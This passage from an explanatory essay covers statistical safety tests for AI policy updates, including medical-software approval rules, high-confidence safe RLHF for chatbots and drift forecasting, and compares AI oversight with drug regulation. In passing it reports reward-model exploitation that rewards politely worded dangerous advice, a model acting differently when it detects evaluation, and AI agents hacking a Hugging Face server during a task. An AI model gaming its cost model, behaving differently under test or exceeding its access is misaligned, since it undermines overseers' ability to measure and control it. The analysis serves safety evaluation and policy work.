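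They compared several approval rules over 50 runs of each simulation. In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals got slowly worse. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Any single update was acceptable, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

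| Approval rule | Steady decline: final specificity and sensitivity | Ups and downs: final specificity and sensitivity | Ups and downs: average bad approvals in the worst 15-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 0.787, 0.788 | 0.697, 0.697 | 0 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.719, 0.715 | 0.801, 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.778, 0.779 | 0.749, 0.749 | 6.3 |
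| Compare with every approved version | 0.781, 0.778 | 0.799, 0.799 | 0 |

The rule that compared each update with the last version lost about seven points on each measure when the proposals steadily declined, more than the five-point margin allowed for a single update. The rule that compared each update with the original prevented this, but it did badly when the proposals went up and down in quality. The original was weak in that case, so almost any proposal passed, and the software's quality rose and fell with the proposals. Its final quality was still five points above the original's. Comparing with a fixed original therefore keeps the software from falling far below its starting point but doesn't protect later gains.

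Comparing each proposal with every approved version did well in both cases. This rule puts each proposal through a group-sequential test with up to five looks at newly collected data. The test compares the proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first comparison it fails. A proposal can be wrongly approved only if it passes the comparison with the first version it should lose to, so one error limit covers the whole list. Feng and colleagues also gave the series a budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-step window to 0.2. Each new test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Because the budget is replenished, the number of bad approvals could still grow over hundreds of steps.

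Another version of the rule adds to the budget whenever an update proves to be an improvement, an idea called alpha-investing. Feng and colleagues counted only proven improvements, because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

Stricter approval rules slow improvement when the proposed updates are good. In a simulation where each new version was four points better than the last approved one, specificity averaged 0.753 over the run under the rule that compares with every version, 0.770 under the rule that uses the last version, and 0.790 when every update was accepted. All three ended at about 0.80. The measured number of bad approvals was far below the permitted 0.2 in these simulations, so the rule may be stricter than it needs to be. Feng and colleagues assumed for most of the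 study that the patient population stays the same, and they left out software that chooses treatments. They doubt that any fully automatic rule can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly, and suggest experts could review the software every couple of years.

Treatment policies are harder to compare with their earlier versions than diagnostic software is, because a team can run every version of the software on the same new scans. To compare a treatment policy with the original, the team has to keep using the original for some patients or reweight the records collected under it, and the importance weights grow as the policies become more different. An absolute threshold removes the need for this comparison, provided the user can say how much harm is acceptable.

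### Planned changes to medical software

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration, which until then had required manufacturers to lock their software before approval. In December 2022, Congress gave the idea a legal basis in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the agency accepts the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new application.

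The statute requires the device to remain safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer whose updates all fail their tests still has an acceptable product. The Seldonian guarantee has no such requirement, and it treats No Solution Found as safe even when the existing policy is harmful.

Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the law, only the version that the agency cleared or approved before the planned changes can serve as a predicate. A device can therefore change many times under its plan without lowering the standard for later devices. The standard can still drift through separate applications, because each newly cleared device can become a predicate.

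The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain. It is nonbinding and also applies to software that updates itself automatically. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's 2025 reissue keeps these three parts. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer also sets its acceptance criteria in advance.

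The statute lets the agency impose performance requirements on the changes but sets no error rate, either for one update or for a series. A manufacturer could add one by writing an error-spending schedule into the plan's test methods, along with a rule that each update must match both the originally authorised version and the latest one. The agency could then judge the whole series of updates before the first one.

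## When the measured cost or the conditions change

Every bound in the earlier sections assumes that the recorded cost measures the harm the user cares about and that the policy will run under the conditions that produced the data. Neither layer of probability in the guarantee covers an error in these assumptions. δ allows for an unlucky sample from the right source. If the source or the cost measure is wrong, more data will tighten the bound without correcting the error.

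Language models raise both problems, because no instrument measures the harm in a reply the way a glucose meter measures blood sugar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, applies the Seldonian safety test to chatbots, with one prompt and the model's reply as an episode.

### A safety test for chatbots

The method starts with people who compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the more harmful one. From these labels a neural network, the cost model, learns to give each prompt x and reply y a score C(x, y), such that

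Pr( people mark y as more harmful than y′ ) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(x, y′) − C(x, y))).

If one reply scores 1 point higher than the other, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that people will mark it as more harmful. If it scores 3 points higher, the odds are about 20 to 1. A second network, the reward model, learns to score helpfulness from separate labels. Both ideas come from an earlier method, Safe RLHF.

The algorithm then trains the language model to earn higher helpfulness scores without moving too far from its starting point. Safe RLHF also requires the average cost to stay at or below a threshold d. Chittepu and colleagues use a more pessimistic constraint,

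average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ d,

so that the trained model is likely to pass the test that follows. A penalty enforces the constraint, and its weight rises automatically while the model violates it, so the user doesn't have to guess the weight.

With 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test's margin is 0.02 standard deviations. If each training batch holds 128 replies, as the reported settings suggest, K is about 0.5, so the training target is roughly 25 times as far below the threshold as the test requires.

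In the last step, the candidate answers prompts that the algorithm set aside before training. The cost model scores the replies, and the algorithm returns the candidate if the t-test's upper bound on the average cost is at most d. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the user can go back to the original model. (The printed pseudocode compares the bound with 0 whatever d is, so with d = −9 it would approve a model whose average cost is −5. The formal definition subtracts d, so this is probably a slip.)

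A new insulin calculator can't be tried on a patient without risk, but a new chatbot can answer thousands of prompts in a laboratory before any user sees a reply, so the test needs no importance weights. The test's drawback is that a program assigns the cost.

### Results on three small models

The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of the new method's replies as safe. When both methods' replies were safe, the reward model scored the new method's reply higher than Safe RLHF's in 70% of cases for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. The cost and reward models had also guided the training, so Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare replies to 100 new prompts as well.

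| Model and question | New method better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The gain in helpfulness is clear, but the gain in harmlessness is less certain. If the two models were equally harmless, gaps at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time for LLaMA and 10% for Qwen.

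Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running their 30 trials at δ = 0.1 with the smallest of the three language models, and no trial returned an unsafe model. The 9.5% upper limit on the failure rate assumes the trials are independent, but the researchers resampled each training set of 1,000 from the same pool of data. The trials show that the pessimistic training worked, but they give no evidence that the test can catch an unsafe candidate, because it never had to reject one.

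Another experiment trained LLaMA3.2-3B once with each method at each of five thresholds, then checked the average cost on a large separate set of prompts.

| Threshold d | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| New method | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A likely explanation is that Safe RLHF trains toward the threshold without a margin, so the model can end up slightly above it when the threshold is hard to reach. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a single trial can't establish Safe RLHF's failure rate. It can't establish their own method's failure rate either.

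### What the score measures

The cost model counts a single reply as safe if its score is at most 0. In the 30 trials and the table of thresholds, "safe" describes a whole chatbot and means that the average of C is at most d. The guarantee is

Pr_D( E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the average runs over prompts like those in the data and the returned model's replies to them. Three features of C weaken the connection between this statement and harm to users.

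The labels don't determine where zero lies, because the cost model learns only from differences between two replies to the same prompt. If we add 5 to every score, the cost model fits the labels exactly as well as before, but a chatbot with an average cost of −3 now has an average of 2 and fails at d = 0. The fit is also unchanged if we add a different number for each prompt. Safe RLHF dealt with this by adding training terms that raise the scores of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out but still treat zero as the line between harmful and harmless.

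Comparing the new chatbot with the old one avoids the problem. If both answer the same prompts, any number added to the scores for a prompt is the same for both chatbots and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The safety test can then put an upper bound on the average difference, and the threshold means "no more harmful than the old chatbot".

Even with a sensible zero, costs can be negative, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies score +9 and the other 90% score −1. The average is 0, so the chatbot counts as safe at a threshold of 0. If the harmless replies scored −1.2 instead, the average would be −0.18, and the chatbot would pass a t-test on 4,000 prompts about 99% of the time. Markov's inequality, used earlier to turn a limit on the average into a limit on catastrophes, doesn't apply because it requires costs that are never negative.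 The threshold alone doesn't limit the share of harmful replies. For example, half could score +9 if the other half scored −9.

The user can fix this by counting harmful replies instead of averaging scores. Give a reply a cost of 1 if its score is above zero and 0 otherwise, and set d = 1%. The expected cost is then the share of replies that the cost model scores as harmful. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the chatbot passes an exact test if at most 31 replies are scored as harmful. This requires a score of zero to separate harmless replies from harmful ones, so the cost model would need the extra training terms or some human labels.

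The cost model still makes mistakes, and training exploits them. Suppose the cost model underrates dangerous advice when the wording is polite. A chatbot in training then gets a lower measured cost by giving dangerous advice politely, and it will do the same on the held-out prompts, where the cost model makes the same mistake. Held-out data protect against a candidate that did well by luck, which doesn't repeat on new records, but not against one that exploits an error in the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues describe this effect for reward models, where the score can keep rising while the quality of the replies falls.

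Other evaluations of language models share the problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines scores that rest on "proxy chains whose validity is assumed rather than justified". Here, annotators' opinions stand in for harm to users, the cost model imitates those opinions, and its outputs are averaged. A team can remove the cost model from the chain by having people judge a random sample of the candidate's replies. If they find nothing harmful in 299 replies, the team can be 95% confident that people would judge fewer than 1% of all the candidate's replies harmful.

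### A different mix of prompts

Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. They expect this assumption to fail in practice, because harmful prompts that were rare may become common and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Suppose a chatbot's replies have a cost of +9 on manipulative prompts and −1 on all others. If 5% of the prompts in the data are manipulative, the average cost is −0.5, and the chatbot passes at a threshold of 0. If the share later rises to 15%, the average cost becomes +0.5, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A smaller δ would not have prevented this, because the test result was correct for the old mix of prompts.

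When the user knows the new mix in advance, importance weights can correct for it. Each manipulative prompt in the safety data gets a weight of 0.15/0.05 = 3, and every other prompt gets 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The weighted average is +0.5, and the test rejects the chatbot. Fairness researchers apply this idea to classifiers when the share of one group, such as a race or sex, differs between the training data and the place where the classifier is used.

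The user may know only that between 5% and 20% of prompts will be manipulative. The algorithm can then compute the upper bound for every share in that range and approve the chatbot only if every bound is at most d. It doesn't have to divide δ among the shares, because one of them is the true share, and if the chatbot is unsafe there, that bound will be at most d with probability no more than δ.

The correction assumes that the prompts within each group stay the same. If users invent a new kind of manipulative prompt, the safety data contain no examples of it, so reweighting the data cannot account for it.

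A change in the policy is easier to correct for, because the user knows both policies' action probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* relies on this when it treats the new policy's choice of actions as the only difference between past and future data. It notes in a footnote that this assumption holds only if the environment is stationary.

Corrupted data can also void a safety test, because the proof requires independent records from the source that the policy will face in use.

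A model that behaves differently during tests breaks the same assumption, because the test then measures a policy that users never encounter. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test. The model then cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions. The report also offers an innocent explanation, which is that the model may recognise misuse in real use partly by considering whether a request is a test. Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which noticing the test raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate, and another that found little effect in openly available reasoning models.

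### Forecasting in a drifting environment

Conditions can also change steadily, for example when a patient's sensitivity to insulin rises or falls over months. Suppose a new calculator's score would have fallen evenly from 0.8 to 0.5 over the period of the records, while the old one always scored 0.6. The new one's average is 0.65, so with enough data a standard safety test will almost certainly approve it, even though it is already worse than the old one and still declining.

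Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, changed the guarantee so that it refers to the future. If the data cover episodes 1 to k, the requirement is

Pr_D( expected reward of a(D) in episode k + h ≥ baseline's expected reward in episode k + h ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h is how far ahead the user wants to look. No algorithm can meet this requirement and still return new policies if the environment may change arbitrarily, because the past would then reveal nothing about episode k + h.

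A limit on how fast the environment changes doesn't help much. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy's expected total reward can move from one episode to the next, and show by example that the bound can't be improved. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, total discounted rewards lie between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of an action's results can change by a total of 0.001 per episode, the expected total reward can change by up to 9.9 per episode. After about 20 episodes, the bound allows a change as large as the whole range of possible total rewards.

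The method therefore assumes directly that each policy's expected reward follows a smooth curve over time that a fixed set of sine and cosine waves can describe. A standard safety test corresponds to the case where this curve is a horizontal line. For each past episode, the algorithm uses importance weights to estimate the reward the candidate policy would have earned. It then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to episode k + h.

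The margin comes from the wild bootstrap. The algorithm measures how far each estimate lies from the fitted curve, flips the sign of each deviation at random, adds the deviations back to the curve and fits a new curve. The spread of the forecasts from many such curves shows how uncertain the original forecast is. The baseline's future performance is uncertain too, so the algorithm computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, each with an error limit of δ/2. It approves the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is higher than the baseline's upper bound.

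The theorem guarantees the right error rate only as the number of episodes grows without limit, so the guarantee is approximate for any real data set. The algorithm also reuses safety data from one update to the next, which the theorem doesn't cover. Chandak and colleagues accept this reuse because fresh data for every test would make the margins much wider, and they expect the resulting error to be small compared with the error from ignoring the drift.

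Their simulations support this. In one, a program recommends products to a user whose interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each method's policy was worse than the baseline when the permitted rate was 5%. The figures are averages over 1,000 settings of each algorithm, so they don't depend on a lucky choice of settings.

| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
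| Forecast with safety test | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

In this simulation, the test that assumed no change was riskiest when change was slow. Fast change makes the estimates noisier, which widens the margins, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often. With slow change, the estimates look reliable and the algorithm switches to policies that are about to become worse. The forecasting method improved the policy more than that test did whenever there was drift, but less when there was none, because it allowed for trends that didn't exist.

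The second simulation modeled a patient with type 1 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity varies. The patient's results don't exactly follow the kind of curve the forecasting method assumes, but the method still kept its failure rate near 5%, while the other safety test failed far more often. Both simulations were designed to change smoothly.

Chandak and colleagues warn that their method isn't safe if conditions change abruptly, for example when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. The method also requires that the policy's actions don't influence how conditions change. Chatbots can violate both requirements. A trick for getting harmful replies can spread among users within a day, and people look for such tricks because of how the current chatbot responds. A curve fitted to last year's prompts would not predict the sudden spread or the effect of the chatbot's own replies.

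## Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulators have dealt with many of these problems for decades. They let companies sell a medicine to millions of people after trials on a few thousand, and everyday use never quite matches the trials. The evidence for an approval has the same form as the Seldonian guarantee, in that it shows, with a controlled probability of error, that the drug has an acceptable average effect in a population. Regulators have added many safeguards to address what this evidence leaves open.

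### A trial and a safety test side by side

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison, either a placebo or the existing treatment. They then compare the average results of the two groups.

| Clinical trial | Safe policy improvement |
|---|---|
| The patients who happened to enrol, and the group each one landed in | The data set D |
| One patient's outcome | The cost of one episode |
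| Average benefit over the comparison | The baseline's expected cost minus the new policy's |
| Significance level | δ |
| Existing treatment | Baseline policy |
| Refusal of approval | No Solution Found |

Drug approval most closely matches the held-out safety test, because a company settles on a drug and a dose before its final trials, just as the algorithm chooses its candidate before the test on D₂.

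The FDA has traditionally based approval on at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. By convention, each trial uses a significance level of 5%, split evenly between apparent benefit and apparent harm, so a drug with no effect looks beneficial in 2.5% of trials. The chance that it looks beneficial in both trials is 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600, far below the usual δ of 5%. A company that ran five trials and submitted the best two would raise the chance to 0.6%. This is hard to do, according to Carpenter and Ezell (2024) in *An FDA for AI?*, because every drug under study in the United States has to be registered with the FDA, so the agency knows which trials took place.

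The match is weaker for side effects. The significance level limits the chance of approving a useless drug, but for most side effects, researchers only check whether they were noticeably more common in the treated group. Suppose a drug raises the rate of heart attacks during the trial from 1% to 1.5%. With 750 patients in each group, the difference would fail to reach significance about six times in seven. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 7,700 patients per group. A Seldonian safety test reverses the burden of proof, since a candidate fails unless the data show that its expected harm is below d.

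### Who is harmed when the average improves

Suppose 50% of patients survive with the old treatment and 60% with the new one. If we assume each patient would either survive or die under each treatment, there are four kinds of patient. These survival rates are consistent with very different mixtures of the four kinds.

| Kind of patient | Nobody harmed | Outcomes unrelated | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
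| Survives with either treatment | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Dies with either treatment | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Survives only with the new one | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Survives only with the old one | 0% | 20% | 40% |

In every column, half of the patients survive with the old treatment and 60% with the new one. The share harmed by the switch, in the last row, can be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody sees what the other would have done. A trial with a million patients would estimate the two survival rates almost exactly but would not narrow that range.

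If the survival rate is p₀ with the old treatment and p₁ with the new one, the share of patients harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these bounds to Gadbury and colleagues (2004). Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the exact share only in special cases, such as when all patients with the same characteristics have the same outcome under one of the treatments. He also shows how to narrow the range by computing the bounds for each group of similar patients and averaging them.

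Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In one group, the new treatment lowers survival from 90% to 70%. In the other, it raises survival from 10% to 50%. The overall survival rates are still 50% and 60%, but now the share harmed must lie between 10% and 20%. Doctors could give the new treatment only to the second group, which would raise overall survival to 70% and cut the share harmed to at most 5%. That policy could still harm somebody, and no trial of this kind could show whether it does.

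More detailed characteristics don't necessarily narrow the range further. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* proves that two well-chosen groups are enough to reach the best possible lower bound, and that the same is true of the upper bound. For the lower bound, one group contains the types of patients who do better on average with the new treatment, and the other contains everyone else. The difficulty is determining which group each patient belongs to.

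Requiring a policy only to match its baseline on average leaves the same gap, because the new policy may harm people the old one would have spared. An absolute threshold closes most of the gap when harm is rare. Everyone newly harmed is among those harmed under the new policy, so if harm counts as 1 and everything else as 0, their share is at most J(θ), which is at most d for a safe policy. With d = 0.01, at most 1% of cases can involve new harm. The range in the survival example is wide because 40% of patients die even with the new treatment.

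Policies can also be easier to study than drugs. An insulin user can try the old calculator on some days and the new one on others, so researchers can compare that person's averages under each. A tester can give a chatbot's old and new versions the same prompts and count those on which only the new version gives a harmful reply.

### Harms too rare for the trials

Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening (European Medicines Agency, *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure*, 1995). For each number of people in the guideline, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of a reaction that none of them had.

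| Patients who take the drug | For how long | Highest rate still compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any length of time | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 |

The 3% figure for one year appears in the guideline, which also states that regulators don't expect the studies to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 people has a 22% chance of not occurring among 1,500 people. If two million people then take the drug, about 2,000 will have the reaction.

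For example, the FDA approved the diabetes drug troglitazone in January 1997, after trials in which about 2,500 people took it and none developed liver failure. On that evidence, the rate of liver failure could still have been as high as 1 in 840. By March 2000, when the manufacturer withdrew the drug at the FDA's request, about 1.9 million Americans had taken it. FDA reviewers later counted 94 reports of liver failure, or about 1 in 20,000 users. Doctors don't report every case, so the true rate was probably higher.

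At a rate of 1 in 20,000, a group of 2,500 patients has an 88% chance of including no case. If the real rate were ten times the reported one, that chance would still be 29%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have taken about 60,000 patients without a case, 24 times as many as the trials had. The trials had correctly shown that the drug lowered blood sugar on average.

The trials had also shown a warning sign, as about 2% of patients on the drug had sharply raised liver enzymes, compared with 0.6% on placebo. Mild signs of damage are often far more common than the damage itself, so a modest trial can detect them. The same should hold for some policies, so a tester could count near misses as well as catastrophes.

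### After approval

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay reported 123 new safety events after approval: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety communications. They affected 71 drugs, or 32%, and the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

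In newer studies, the share of drugs with safety problems after approval depends on which events are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a later safety action for 36 (69%) of the 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Most of those actions were ordinary additions to the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. By their definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) were affected, though over a shorter time. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports that 69% of drugs for rare diseases had some safety event, but only 14.5% had a serious one.

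These percentages aren't error rates, because a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that the safety communications showed the FDA was doing a good job of following new drugs. A withdrawal for safety is closer to discovering that a returned policy is unsafe. Of the 222 American drugs, 3 (1.4%) were withdrawn for safety. *How safe are new drugs?* counted 19 such withdrawals among the 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 (3.6%). The true share of unacceptable drugs is probably higher, since some harms go unnoticed.

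Regulators rely on several other measures to find and limit these harms:

- **Follow-up studies.** The FDA can require a company to keep studying its drug. Of 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies don't always deliver. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, in which companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments five years later.
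- **Reports.** Companies and doctors report suspected reactions, which is how the liver failures from troglitazone came to light. It can be slow. For withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the first report came a median of four years after launch and the first withdrawal after ten, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*.
- **Labels.** A label states the dose, the patients who shouldn't take the drug and the tests they need during treatment. It keeps use close to the conditions of the trials, which a safety test for a policy simply assumes.
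- **Withdrawal.** The regulator can reverse an approval. Troglitazone left the market after similar drugs with less risk to the liver had become available, so the standard for what is acceptable can rise after approval.
- **Consent.** A doctor explains the known risks, and the patient can refuse or can accept a high risk because the disease is worse. The threshold d allows no such choice, because one user sets it for everyone the policy affects. Some of those people may not have chosen the policy at all, like a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

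Doctors also watch how each patient responds and change the treatment if it doesn't suit them. They use the average result from the trial to choose a first treatment, but they don't expect it to show what is right for each patient.

### The case for approving AI like drugs

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, recommended to Congress an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. That year, Anderljung and colleagues suggested, in a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, that companies should need a government licence to deploy the most capable models widely, and possibly to develop them. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also made the comparison with drug approval. He said in a podcast quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work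 to convince the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI".

The best argument for requiring approval concerns incentives. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak observe that large technology firms often treat fines as a cost of doing business. A company that can't sell anything without approval has a much stronger reason to produce evidence. Carpenter and Ezell add that tests and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would collect on its own, and a company with more products on the way has reason to keep the regulator's trust.

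The veto matters because review alone has little force. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without any consequence isn't meaningful oversight. She compares AI companies, which mostly test their own products behind closed doors, with drug companies, which must run trials under the FDA's rules.

Some company leaders want a different kind of gate. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests. He based the proposal on the aviation regulator. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body that would have up to 30 days to review each model, with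 review voluntary at first. Neither proposal, as reported, includes a number for δ or d.

### The case against

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for drug-style approval of AI exist yet. A molecule stays the same after approval, but customers and other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which changes its risks. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have ways of measuring it. For the most capable AI systems, nobody has a complete list of possible harms, let alone their probabilities, so the guarantee has no agreed cost c(H). They also point out that a model may behave better in tests than in use.

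Others object to the power that an approval requirement would give the government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that an approval agency would be open to industry capture and political pressure, but it considered the existing informal system worse in some ways. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes that system: under an executive order of June 2026, companies give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release, without published criteria. A formal system would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals. De Mooy accepts review before release in principle and asks for published thresholds and deadlines.

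The most common complaints are about time and cost. One analyst told Sky News Arabia that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while an AI model is out of date in six months, and that only the largest companies could pay for approval. He would rather make companies carry insurance and pay for the harm they cause. His point about cost is fair, but his point about time assumes that testing AI would take as long as a drug trial. Much of a trial's length comes from waiting for patients to enrol and for their bodies to respond. A chatbot can answer 299 prompts in minutes, and a large company could run even the 13.8 million clean episodes needed for a risk of one in a million, though judging the answers would take longer.

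### Patients fail separately

Everyone who takes a dangerous drug is exposed to the same fault, much as every copy of a bad policy has the same fault. But patients start treatment at different times and their bodies differ, so the harm appears case by case. Troglitazone's liver failures were spread over three years, and the early ones helped protect later patients. Copies of one policy, however, can all encounter the same trigger on the same day and fail together.

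This also affects tests before release. Suppose that on one day in 50 something makes every copy of a policy fail, such as a new trick for fooling chatbots. The policy then fails in 2% of episodes, twice the limit in the running example. If the tester runs 299 episodes on 299 separate days, the policy passes only 0.24% of the time. If all 299 are run on one day, it passes 98% of the time, because the episodes are not independent and the tester has sampled only one day. Drug trials get some protection from this by recruiting patients over months and at many hospitals. A regulator of AI would have to ask for tests under many separate conditions, and the number of conditions would matter more than the number of prompts.

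Copies can also act together. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a Hugging Face server. Since the agents were working for their own developer, approval before sale would not necessarily have prevented it. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same problem when they ask whether some development work should need approval too. Unlike a failed drug sitting on a shelf, an unreleased model can be stolen and used.

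Copies of a model are easier to control than pills in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off every copy at once, as Anthropic did in 2026 when export controls forced it to shut down its most capable models for nineteen days. This doesn't work for models that anyone can download, and a sudden withdrawal disrupts every business that depends on the model.

Drug approval took decades to develop. The American law of 1906 allowed the government to remove drugs from sale but not to block new ones. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they work in 1962, both times after a crisis. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop the same way, starting with registration and incident reports. They also see a weakness in that approach, since the worst failures of AI may be hard to recover from.
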